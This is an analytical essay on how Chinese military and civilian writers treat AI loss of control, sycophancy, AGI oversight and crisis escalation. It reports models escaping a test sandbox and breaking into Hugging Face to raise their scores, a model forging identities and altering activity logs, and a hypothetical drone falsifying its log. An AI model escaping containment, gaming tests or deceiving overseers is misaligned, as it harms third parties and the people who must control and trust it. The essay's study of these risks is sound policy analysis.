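In the PLA essay *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, published on 29 July, Wen and Yang (2026) name data poisoning as a new kind of security threat, along with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. They write about AI governance in general and do not discuss data poisoning on the battlefield. They consider AI safety "in the end a technical problem" that technical progress has to solve.

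Worries about backdoors also affect the meaning of another common word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"). Kong and colleagues use it in two ways in one essay. They ask for core technology to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that China should be able to make its own chips, basic software and algorithm frameworks, but they also ask for an agent's behaviour to remain within a controllable range, meaning that it should do what people intend. A military could stop relying on foreign suppliers entirely and still field an agent that surprises its operators. PLA promises of "controllable" AI therefore have to be read in context, because some of them concern only who makes the technology.

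### When the battlefield differs from the training data

An AI can also go wrong because it learned from the wrong examples, even if its design is sound and no enemy has tampered with it. Authors in Takagi's sample warned that accidental or deliberate bias in the training data could make a weapon malfunction. They pointed out that the methods behind speech recognition and self-driving cars succeeded because civilian life produces enormous amounts of data. War produces less, and much of it is incomplete, distorted or faked. A system that learns by finding correlations will also find them in bad data, and it can't distinguish the ones that reflect real causes from the ones that don't.

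Even a small mismatch between training data and real conditions can do great harm. Suppose a recognizer tells missile launchers from trucks correctly 99 per cent of the time, in a training set where half of the vehicles are launchers. In a real province, only one vehicle in a thousand may be a launcher. Among a thousand vehicles, the recognizer will probably find the launcher, but it will also mistake about ten of the 999 trucks for launchers. About ten out of eleven alarms are then false, though the software is as accurate on each type of vehicle as it was in the laboratory. Anyone watching drones attack those trucks would probably say the drones were out of control, though the software's designers would call it a data problem.

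Kong and colleagues accept part of this diagnosis. They write that the scale, quality and diversity of data directly affect how well an agent performs, and they want the PLA to build datasets that cover many kinds of battlefield and target. But they treat data mainly as "nourishment" that makes agents more capable, and they do not mention it when they discuss loss of control later in the essay.

Language models can fail in a similar way. They sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucination. As early as 2023, PLA writers explained that ChatGPT predicts each next word from probabilities in its training data, and that it cannot recognize its own errors or update itself in real time. This accounts for the random answers on unfamiliar military subjects that some of them warned about. The model does not separately check whether an enemy battalion exists before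 describing it.

The same year, PLA Daily's first article on ChatGPT proposed a use in which hallucination would be especially dangerous. As Zhang Tong reported in *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, Mao Weihao of the Army Command College in Nanjing suggested that the software could produce comprehensive battlefield reports in wartime. A commander can ask a staff officer for the source of a false report, but a language model may invent the source too. Mao also discussed the software's general weaknesses and argued that human innovation could provide the edge over it.

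### What the navy told its sailors

*People's Navy*, the official newspaper of China's navy, ran a series to help sailors understand intelligentized warfare. The US Naval War College translated one article from the series, by Zhang Long (2024), as *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang disagreed with both people who dismiss military AI and people who think it can do anything. The translators' institute described the article as a "sober assessment" of the challenges facing the navy.

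One limit that Zhang sees on AI is political. Zhang argued that AI can transform the form of war but not its essence, which remains "the politics of bloodshed". On this view, war still serves politics, just wars still differ from unjust ones, and soldiers and the common people still determine the outcome. These claims follow from party doctrine and would hold however good the software became, so they are little help in understanding what a machine might do wrong.

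In the same passage, Zhang predicted that swarms and mixed teams of people and machines would become the main way of fighting, and that some weapon systems would have only a weak centre, or none. Together these trends would "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". Zhang warned that AI might make it easier to start a war and harder to recognize one. But in this passage Zhang presented the end of human-centred control as a trend in military development and did not suggest that it was itself a loss of control.

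Another, more enthusiastic article in the series highlighted how unmanned systems make operations more flexible by eliminating the need for command and control, according to the institute's director, Christopher Sharman. Another PLA author could reasonably call this *shikong* (loss of control), depending largely on whether the machine left the chain of command by accident or because an officer wanted it to.

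### The commander who follows the machine

A commander can also lose control of a human-centred system without any formal change in command, by signing every order but no longer making the real decisions. This can happen without anyone breaking PLA Daily's promise to keep commanders in charge, which Lim doubts the newspaper can keep.

Kong and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control. Officers who rely too heavily on AI agents lose their military skills and become weaker commanders. If the enemy then destroys the system or it otherwise fails, the force's fighting power drops sharply. The software may give excellent advice throughout, but this makes the problem worse because officers get less practice working without it. The fault lies with the users, and especially with the organization that trains them.

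On 9 June 2026 a PLA Daily writer described a faster version, in which AI gives commanders the answers they want. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper in *Global Policy*, examined it in military software and defined it as a tendency to align with the user's views or preferences even when these are wrong. Liu reports that the PLA Daily writer considered sycophancy far more dangerous in military use than in daily life because the armed forces are quickly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

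The writer blamed how developers train the models and the feedback users give. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then show people pairs of its answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this training unintentionally teaches the model to agree with users even when they are obviously wrong. If a headquarters later trains the model on its officers' ratings, the model will learn to give the answers those particular officers like.

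According to the writer, a sycophantic model in a headquarters distorts its assessments and ignores alternatives until it has validated a choice the commander had already made. The commander ends up in an "information cocoon", a phrase better known from criticism of news feeds that show people only what they already like. Wang and colleagues had found the same phrase in PLA writing from before August 2025, so the worry was not new, but the 2026 article gave it a clearer cause.

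The cocoon is dangerous because software that always agrees can make a commander overconfident. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will land in the north. An honest staff officer, who is right four times out of five, studies the evidence separately and agrees. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Once they agree, the commander should be about 90 per cent confident, since 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.9. Software that would have agreed with any view adds no information, so the commander's confidence should stay at 70 per cent. But a commander who mistakes the software for an honest adviser will become 90 per cent confident, then 97 per cent after asking a second time, and will send the reserves north even though the evidence has not changed.

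The PLA's usual safeguard, requiring a human to make the final decision, does not help much here. It protects against a machine's bad judgement, but if the commander is wrong, a sycophantic machine repeats the error with more confidence and the commander then approves it. Both the commander's error and the training that made the machine sycophantic are at fault. The writer expected this to lead to more tactical and strategic miscalculation, with more losses and collateral damage.

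The writer called for action to keep sycophancy from harming the PLA's operations. If the diagnosis is right, commanders can reduce the problem without waiting for engineers to retrain the model. They can ask it where the enemy is likely to land before suggesting the north themselves, or tell it to make the best case against their own plan. Both methods require an officer who wants to hear bad news. Human flattery is also a problem in a force whose leaders complain of fabricated training results, and some officers may like being flattered by software.

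### The agents that broke out in 2026

In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. Chinese civilian institutions discussed the incident at length. Xinhua's *美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026) reported on 23 July that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that the company had not released. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, but kept the models in an environment cut off from the internet except for a route for installing software.

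The models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that managed this route and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its systems to improve their scores. In its headline, Xinhua used *shikong* for what the models did and credited a Chinese model with saving the day. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to analyse the attack after American models refused to help because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker.

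A day later the website of *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. It retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole Earth into paperclips without any malice. Zhong concludes that a capable system pursuing one goal with enough tools can combine thousands of small, harmless-looking steps into a route its designers never imagined, and then blames American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

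On 5 August China's Ministry of State Security (2026), in *AI开始“自己做决定”*, warned the public that an AI may evade and dismantle safety rules to finish its task. The ministry counted tens of thousands of automated operations in one attack, none of them ordered by a person. It advised people to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin and to keep secrets off the internet.

Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gave the most careful account, in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *AI越界警示* (28 October 2026). By then companies had disclosed more cases. One model had created false identities to push malicious code into a real software project, and altered its activity records when people became suspicious. Others identified their target as probably a real system, but then classed it as part of the test and continued. The academy's own tests found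 that some leading models would attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu wrote that apparent deception can do real harm without human-like intention, but that none of this proves that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own.

Two PLA Daily essays that summer do not mention the break-out, although it was relevant to both. Wen and Yang's essay on keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" was published on 29 July, six days after Xinhua's report. It starts from Xi's speech at that year's World AI Conference, which Zhong had discussed alongside the break-out. Kong and colleagues' essay on military agents followed three weeks later. An agent that leaves its test environment would have been an obvious example of the unexpected behaviour they feared.

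There are several possible reasons the two essays don't mention the incident. Theory articles can take weeks to write and approve, and an essay built around a speech by Xi leaves little room for a news story about an American company. The editors may also have regarded the incident as a civilian matter. The omission doesn't mean that PLA officers missed it, since the state news agency and the security ministry had both publicized it. But neither essay shows military writers applying the incident's lesson to their own AI agents.

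### How close the warnings come to the alignment problem

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry about a narrower kind of lost control. Training rewards behaviour, so a system can learn to behave well for the wrong reason. If it ends up pursuing a goal its operators did not intend, it may have a reason to avoid correction, because correction would stop it from achieving that goal. It might then hide its actions or disable whatever monitors them.

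In the example of the supply truck, suppose training had rewarded the drone's planning software for the number of vehicles destroyed. The software recognizes the truck as friendly and can predict that its operators would forbid the attack. It attacks anyway and changes the log to show an enemy vehicle. The software doesn't need to be conscious or hate people to do this, and nothing has gone wrong with the sensors, the data link or its understanding of the rules.

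One way to compare this with the PLA's warnings is to consider what happens as the machine becomes more capable.

| Danger | Where the main fault lies | Effect of a more capable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon malfunctions or kills civilians | Machine and its designers | Fewer mistakes, but more harm from each if it also gets more freedom |
| Enemy hijacks or poisons the system | Enemy | Better at spotting fakes, but a more valuable prize |
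| Training data do not match the battlefield | Machine's training | Usually copes better with unfamiliar situations |
| Commander follows the machine | User, and training that rewards flattery | Harder to overrule, and more persuasive when it flatters |
| AI pursues its own aims against its operators | Goals learned in training | Better at getting around its operators |

Wen and Yang's faith in technical progress makes the most sense for malfunctions and poor data. Progress is much less reassuring when a system has the wrong aims, unless it is specifically progress in making such systems safe.

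Of the PLA's warnings, the article on sycophancy comes closest to how alignment researchers explain the cause of losing control. Developers want true assessments but reward the ones people approve of, so the model learns to produce answers that win approval. Many alignment researchers study sycophancy as a mild case of a system learning the wrong goal. But the system in the PLA Daily article gives in to people too easily rather than resisting them, and an officer who notices the flattery can stop using it.

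Kong and colleagues come closest to describing the effect. They expect agents to become less predictable as they become more autonomous, and they say agents can keep learning and improving their own algorithms. They acknowledge that this self-improvement creates uncertainty, though they mean uncertainty about how to define an agent. They also warn of agents that "deviate from the predetermined *mubiao*" (偏离预定目标), but this key phrase is ambiguous because *mubiao* can mean either a goal or a target. It could describe an AI that has abandoned its assigned purpose or a weapon that attacks the wrong thing. The essay uses the word in both senses elsewhere.

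None of these PLA texts describes a machine that understands what its operators want and works around them. Wang and colleagues likewise found little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency", RAND's term for AI systems acting on their own outside human control. PLA Daily's January 2025 article on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, considers much more powerful machines. Writers on present-day systems assume that a machine out of control has failed in some way. Kong and colleagues therefore want several "safety valves" in every agent. Such a valve could stop a faulty drone, but it might not stop a system like OpenAI's models, which looked for a flaw in the barrier around them and found one.

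## Has any PLA text asked whether people could control an AI smarter than themselves?

On 21 January 2025 PLA Daily printed a full-page article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, in which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) asked whether people could still supervise an artificial general intelligence that had become smarter than them. They did not answer the question, and PLA writers have since mostly gone back to writing about AI that the army can use now.

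Both authors belong to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, in which officers give orders to simulated forces and software works out the results. Xi signed the order awarding Hu a military merit citation. By 2020, users of the PLA's education platform had played Hu's audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times.

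Hu knows what simulations can do, but much of the PLA Daily article consists of open questions and opinions borrowed from foreign authors. It also appeared on a theory page, so it doesn't commit the PLA to Hu's views. The translator who posted an annotated English version on the forum LessWrong in 2026 therefore went a little far in writing that when Hu discusses AGI there, "it is not futurism".

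### More than a better weapon

Rong and Hu begin with sceptics who call AI merely an "enabling" technology (赋能, *funeng*), which makes existing weapons smarter without changing war. The sceptics can point to cyberweapons, which many countries once expected to transform war but now look somewhat overrated. Rong and Hu reply that AGI would react faster and know more than people do, and above all that it would speed up science. On this view, an army with AGI would not only improve its existing drones but might also develop, in one year, weapons that its rivals had expected to face in ten. Rong and Hu therefore want the PLA to treat AGI as a priority.

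The authors use the term AGI loosely, however, and some of their claims about it are really about the chatbots of 2024. The editor's note defines AGI as intelligence on a par with people's, but they call large language models "a representative form of AGI". They also count present uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and logistics, as evidence that AGI is more than an enabling technology.

### Would AGI end war, or deter it?

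The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin because governments misjudge each other's strength or will. If two countries each think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, because the chances add up to 120 per cent. If an AGI could convince both that the true odds were 60 to 40, the weaker country would have a good reason to settle. Some scholars infer from this that AGI would make war rarer, or even end it.

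Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce miscalculations, but not that it would end war. Some wars have other causes, and AGI is so opaque and unfamiliar that it would create an "artificial intelligence fog". A government that trusted AGI's forecasts too much might also take a desperate gamble. In the example, each country would probably have its own AGI and no way to check the other's estimate.

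Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could be the ultimate deterrent, a force so powerful that nobody can use it, like nuclear weapons when each side can destroy the other. If people keep the authority to fire, they write, AGI will deter much less, but if AGI gets it, a machine that has nothing to do with the people concerned will decide whether those people live or die. They add that language models in a wargame study "suddenly launched nuclear attacks".

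The authors don't explain why human authority would weaken deterrence, but the likely reason is speed. Suppose an enemy can destroy a headquarters in eight minutes, and the officers there need twelve to confirm the attack and agree on a response. The enemy may then hope to escape retaliation by striking first. A machine that fires back within seconds removes that hope, but it would also fire at a false alarm before officers could check whether the attack was real.

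Deterrence does not always need such speed. Nuclear powers have deterred each other for decades while people kept the authority to launch, because missiles hidden in submarines survive a first strike and can still be launched afterward. An AGI-equipped force that could survive an attack could also wait for human orders. The dilemma is most serious for weapons that the enemy can destroy before anyone has time to decide whether to use them.

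### If the machine is cleverer

Right after the passage on firing authority, Rong and Hu suppose that AGI one day surpasses people and ask, "Will we then be unable to supervise and control it?" They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as saying that he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They also mention research teams who think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They call this a question worthy of deep reflection, without discussing it further.

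In these few sentences, Rong and Hu describe a different danger from a stray drone or a poisoned dataset. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2025), in *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）*, a glossary of AI risk terms, found no established Chinese definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI. It distinguished between a system that stops working according to its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage a system. Most PLA warnings concern the first, but Rong and Hu ask about the second, which could happen even if the engineers had made no mistake and no enemy had touched the system.

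Hinton's observation is a reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. Hinton himself has allowed one exception, a baby that controls its mother. Armies offer others, since generals can command codebreakers and physicists much smarter than themselves. But those subordinates need their pay, can go to prison, and have colleagues who may report them. Control over AGI depends partly on whether anything similar would restrain a machine that could copy itself and find the gaps in its supervision. Rong and Hu don't discuss this, although commanding smarter subordinates is a familiar problem for officers.

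Later in the article they do insist on human control, but for other reasons. They write that AI must remain under human control because people might misuse it in a moment of passion, and that it needs human oversight because people train it, so it will never be free of bias. The translator found human impulses a strange argument for more human control. It makes more sense if the idea is for a calm organization to restrain an impulsive individual. Neither reason addresses the problem Hinton raised, and a rule that people must supervise a superintelligence won't help if they turn out to be unable to.

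Rong and Hu also write that AI must be "aligned" to human values. They put the word, which alignment researchers also use, in quotation marks. They suggest no method, and they don't say whose values they mean or how anyone could tell whether a machine had adopted them. Their use of the word shows that they had come across the idea, but it is no evidence that the National Defense University works on the problem.

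### The nature and theory of war

When discussing whether AGI would change the nature of war, Rong and Hu consider how a machine could gain power through persuasion. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that computers don't need to send out killer robots because they could get people to pull the trigger. They also wonder whether people might come to worship AGI as a new deity. In war itself, however, the danger they describe is that malicious people will use AGI to create a false picture of the battlefield and break a country's will to fight.

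An enemy that won this way might shed no blood, and the authors ask whether "force" would still belong in the definition of war. They conclude that war may change in form but not in essence. It would still compel an enemy to submit, and it would still depend on "human nature", by which they mean culture, history, behaviour and values. They think AI could hardly ever reproduce these fully.

Their last question is whether AGI would overturn the theory of war. Language models given classic works to analyse have produced views that Rong and Hu call "not without originality", and the two expect this to improve military theory somewhat. But they say the science of war is also practical, and that AGI is fundamentally incapable of mastering the practical side.

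Hu may have learned from building wargames how much of a real battle a simulation leaves out. But the article gives no argument for the strong claim that a machine could never learn the practice of war, and the claim fits badly with the rest of the article. If it were true, such a machine would be a much less frightening opponent, and an army would have less reason to ask whether it could control one.

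Rong and Hu finish by urging readers to embrace AGI boldly while remaining cautious. They call for stronger oversight, but they want the PLA to focus first on learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. These priorities weaken their warning, because an officer who expects such an attack has a reason to want AGI quickly, before anyone has worked out how to control it. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang tells readers that nobody can halt technological development.

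### A Chinese term with two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose AI". A city that promises to support it may be planning to put adaptable language models into hospitals and factories, or it may be funding a laboratory that wants to build a machine as capable as a person.

PLA Daily spelled out the Chinese term once, with "AGI" beside it, and Rong and Hu then used only the English letters. The translator concludes that they meant AGI in the strong sense. This reading is clearly right for the passage about control, which would make no sense if the machine were only a versatile chatbot.

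Other writers are less consistent in choosing between 通用人工智能 and "AGI". The Tsinghua centre's essay collection on AI in China and the United States, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (June 2026), uses the Chinese term in its introduction for the subject of one essay, but that essay's title uses "AGI". Li and colleagues (2025), in *“人工智能+”科学技术*, quote a Chinese scientist who uses both, calling AI for science a route to 通用人工智能 (AGI).

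The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can also mean human-level AI, even with no English abbreviation beside it. In *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？*, a newspaper interview about whether AI could surpass people, Chen Xue (2026) asked the philosopher Zhao Tingyang to distinguish specialized, general and super AI. Zhao used 通用人工智能 for an all-round intelligence that does not exist yet. In the afterword to Rong and Hu's article, Ye writes of progress from specialized AI to 通用人工智能, which the translator rendered as "general-purpose AI". Zhao draws the same contrast and means AGI, so Ye may have meant AGI too.

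### Does the ambiguity hide a Chinese AGI programme?

Foreign analysts disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI, and much of the disagreement depends on how they translate 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, in October 2025, Matthew Johnson argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. He relied heavily on policy documents that use the term. An analyst who always reads it as AGI will find much more evidence for his view than one who reads it as general-purpose AI.

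Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top. Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, noting that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and that Xi's Politburo study session in April 2025 did not mention it. The translator mostly agrees with them because much of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 also supports this view, since it aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

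This case is weakest on the military. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, and an AGI project there might never appear in a civilian plan. Rong and Hu's article shows that professors at the PLA's top university thought about AGI in the strong sense, and that the Central Military Commission's newspaper published their views. But Rong and Hu mention no Chinese AGI project, and the thinkers they name are all foreign.

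The PLA might not need its own programme, because it could use what Chinese companies build. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI". But Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A PLA planner who believed this would expect the United States to have AGI first, and would therefore see an enemy's surprise attack, the danger Rong and Hu stress at the end, as more urgent than losing control of a Chinese AGI.

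### Did anyone in the PLA take up the question?

The translator saw no follow-up to the article and thought PLA writers had moved on to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models and buying equipment. PLA articles published up to December 2026 largely support this.

Kong and colleagues came closest to asking this in August 2026, when they wrote that military AI agents can improve their own algorithms, but they did not ask what would happen if such an agent became more intelligent than its operators. A month later Xie Siqiang (2026), of the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. Xie warned that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict, and cited a UNESCO expert who compares the threat from militarized AI to that from nuclear weapons. Xie wants international rules to keep technology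 under human control, but the essay does not consider a machine that could outwit the people enforcing those rules.

PLA Daily's Military Forum page also ran an essay titled "Grip the Reins of Artificial Intelligence" that September. The image fits Xi's speech of 17 July, which compared AI to a horse that can run a thousand *li* (500 kilometres) in a day. In *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道*, a Xinhua commentary that the PLA's website republished, Shao, Zhou and Tang (2026) warned that such a horse may escape human control if it has no reins. The comparison makes control look easier than Hinton thinks it is, because a horse is stronger than its rider but not smarter.

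By November, PLA Daily headlines were again describing AI as an enabling technology, an idea Rong and Hu had thought too weak for AGI. *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an article on how AI "enables" combat, called the study of this process the key to gaining an advantage. Two weeks later, in *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, Li Shuwu (2026) proposed using simulated wars and other AI tools to extend military theory and put it into practice. Rong and Hu had expected only modest gains from AI in this field.

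Zhang and Meng described a more autonomous network of drones, soldiers and headquarters. Its members judge threats without waiting for orders, so the network keeps working after the enemy hits a command post. The next day, Zhang Xicheng wrote that failing to respond to intelligentization was itself the greatest risk.

On 8 December Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026) published *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, on how commanders can embrace AI and still control it. They warned officers not to let AI make the final decision on life and death. If a system's orders contradict the operational plan, they wrote, people should immediately take back the authority to decide. This is sensible advice for present software, but it assumes that the commander will notice the contradiction and that the system will let people take over. Rong and Hu's question is harder because a machine smarter than its commander might hide the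 contradiction.

The PLA also has internal journals that outsiders can't read, so an unpublished successor may exist. The March 2026 military theory regulations, which include language against exaggeration, may have discouraged speculative essays, but they came too late to explain why nobody took up the question in 2025.

### What civilians have written

Soldiers can nevertheless find the argument on the PLA's own website, which republished Chen's interview with Zhao on 10 October 2026. Zhao warned that AI might become an independent subject superior to people. He thought it would probably not exterminate them, because without them it would lose its richest source of ideas and be bored to death, but he feared that people would lose their purpose and their future. He advised building only specialized AI and no AGI, the opposite of Rong and Hu's call to embrace AGI boldly.

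Other civilians have gone into more detail about how control could fail. In January 2026 People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, an interview about superintelligence with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that training on people's ratings, the usual way to teach a model human values, would very probably not work on a superintelligence. Zeng also warned against an arms race and favored slowing down a little and making the technology safe.

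China's internet regulator had published a more specific scenario in its September 2024 framework for AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the regulator could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. A year later it added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Censorship of the subject therefore can't explain the PLA's silence. Rong and Hu wrote four months after the framework first appeared, but they never described how an AGI might escape human control.

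## How do they think AI could start or widen a war?

Chinese defence experts fear that AI would make a military crisis too fast and too hard to interpret for either government to stop. Loss of control here means losing control of the crisis, which could happen even if every weapon worked as designed. The fear is awkward for the PLA, which has long taught that a skilful government can control a crisis and gain from it.

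### The belief that a crisis can be managed

PLA theorists think that leaders can steer the course of a war, and call this "war situation control". The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* features the subject prominently. Bresnick (2024) reports in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* that official guidance from 2013 presented measured escalation as a useful way to reach political goals. In this view, a crisis creates opportunities, and a government that handles it well can come out stronger.

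Chinese behaviour in recent crises fits the theory. Beijing cut off military channels with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, it did not answer calls from the American defence secretary. Silence adds pressure because the other side has to guess what China will do next.

A government can gamble like this only if it can stop in time. It has to know what its own forces are doing, be able to call them off, and make the enemy understand that it has called them off. AI could weaken each of these abilities.

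Bresnick read more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war, and almost every one that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology expected AI to increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars linked to the PLA Air Force wrote that AI would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises.

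These authors disagree with a theory that the PLA mostly worked out before it had to think about AI. The theory was already becoming more cautious, and Chinese strategists were always less confident about controlling a nuclear exchange than a conventional one. But Bresnick saw no sign in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its official guidance on crises.

### When machines act faster than leaders decide

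The most common worry in Bresnick's sample is speed, especially if commanders let machines make decisions. If Chinese and American drones collided over the Taiwan Strait and software answered each hostile act within 20 seconds, the machines could make 90 moves in the half hour that leaders in Beijing might need to gather, hear a report and agree on an order. By then, the collision could have grown into a battle. Some authors in the sample feared that autonomous systems would push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

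Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but two armies have no higher body that can impose a pause on both of them.

Speed can also change what governments do before a war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Horowitz (2026) is sceptical about many warnings of this kind, but he accepts that leaders may fear losing a fast war before they can make a considered decision. They might then authorise local commanders in advance to decide on nuclear use. The PLA would find it hard to give up speed, because its main reason for wanting AI is to complete the decision cycle faster than the enemy.

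### Unmanned weapons and the decision to shoot

Zhang Long, whose article the navy printed for its sailors, warned that AI might make it easier to start a war. One likely reason is that unmanned weapons put no crew at risk. A government that would hesitate to send a pilot into disputed airspace may send a drone, and the other side may shoot it down because nobody will die.

Two past incidents show how the presence of a crew can make a confrontation more serious. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, and the two governments argued over an apology. In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, but China gave it back within a week and the matter was soon forgotten.

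These cases also suggest that unmanned weapons could make a crisis less dangerous. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. When an aircraft has no crew, governments may find it easier both to shoot it down and to let such an attack go unanswered, but it is dangerous for them to rely on the other side's restraint. If China and the United States each destroy a few drones a month and neither retaliates, one of them may eventually destroy a drone that the other considers essential, such as one that watches for missile launches.

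### Misread signals

Some of the scholars Bresnick read worried that AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain may show "unexpected behavior". They also thought competition could lead countries to deploy such systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation".

AI could start or widen a war without malfunctioning, through a series of steps that no person wanted, each a reasonable response to the one before. In one hypothetical case, an American patrol drone turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat's mast. A Chinese system classifies the turn as the start of an attack and jams the drone. American software has learned that jamming often comes before missiles, so it recommends that nearby ships spread out. Chinese analysts see the ships spreading out and report that the US Navy is preparing for war.

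In a crisis, governments infer each other's intentions from what their forces do. When a crewed destroyer turns away, the other side can read intent into the move because a captain ordered it. An autonomous ship may turn because of an order, a software setting or an error. An honest explanation of an accident would also be hard to believe, since a government that had attacked on purpose could blame its software too. Beijing's habit of not answering calls would be especially dangerous after an accident, when it would need to explain what had happened.

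### Cyberattacks on command networks

China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 survey of Chinese writing, describes how AI could turn a cyberattack into a nuclear crisis. Its main source for this path is a 2021 article by analysts at the National University of Defense Technology. The path runs roughly as follows:

1. Malicious software enters a military network. It changes its own code to avoid detection and searches for flaws that the defenders do not know about.
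2. It paralyses part of the network that controls nuclear weapons, before the operators understand what is happening.
3. The leaders cannot tell who did it. The attacker may be the United States, or a third party or terrorist group that wants nuclear powers to turn on each other, a danger that Chinese authors call "smart intrusions".
4. The leaders also don't know whether their orders will still reach the missiles in an hour. If their plan is to launch as soon as they detect an attack, they may have only minutes to decide whether this is one.

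The attacker may not have intended any of this. Armies sometimes use the same satellites, cables and headquarters for conventional and nuclear forces, so an American operation to blind China's conventional missiles before a battle over Taiwan could look to Chinese leaders like preparation for a nuclear strike.

American and Chinese experts in a joint security dialogue gave a similar warning in September 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their view that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. That summer's break-outs had made this harder to judge, because a government could now plausibly say that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

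### Why a threatened nuclear force might fire first

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and expects 20 to survive a surprise attack. It can safely wait during a crisis, because 20 missiles could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. But if AI helps the enemy find all but two of the missiles, and missile defences can stop those two, the country would lose its deterrent by waiting. It therefore has a reason to launch first. The enemy knows this, and so has a reason to attack even earlier.

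Chinese experts mostly imagine their own country's nuclear forces as the ones under threat. Zhang Yan of the National Defense University argued in 2018 that accurate long-range conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. In July 2021 a PLA Daily opinion article applied the idea to drone swarms, which it said could get through several layers of air defence and hit missiles, command posts and warning systems. An enemy with such swarms might achieve "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on "mutually assured destruction", the threat that is supposed to deter both sides.

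Other Chinese authors doubt that swarms could do this. According to a 2020 article in the *Journal of International Studies*, drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy reinforced silos and have a much shorter range than ballistic missiles. They would also have trouble finding launchers in mountain caves. Horowitz adds that even if a mobile launcher is found, it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives.

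The same disagreement exists about submarines. China has six submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. The US Navy has 14, and they perform better. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing noted that researchers are studying whether AI puts China's small fleet at particular risk. Cheap underwater drones could wait in the narrow passages that submarines must use to reach the open ocean, then follow the submarines out. Sceptics reply that nobody could deploy enough drones to cover the sea. Horowitz thinks small underwater vehicles would lack the power and communications to track submarines in real time.

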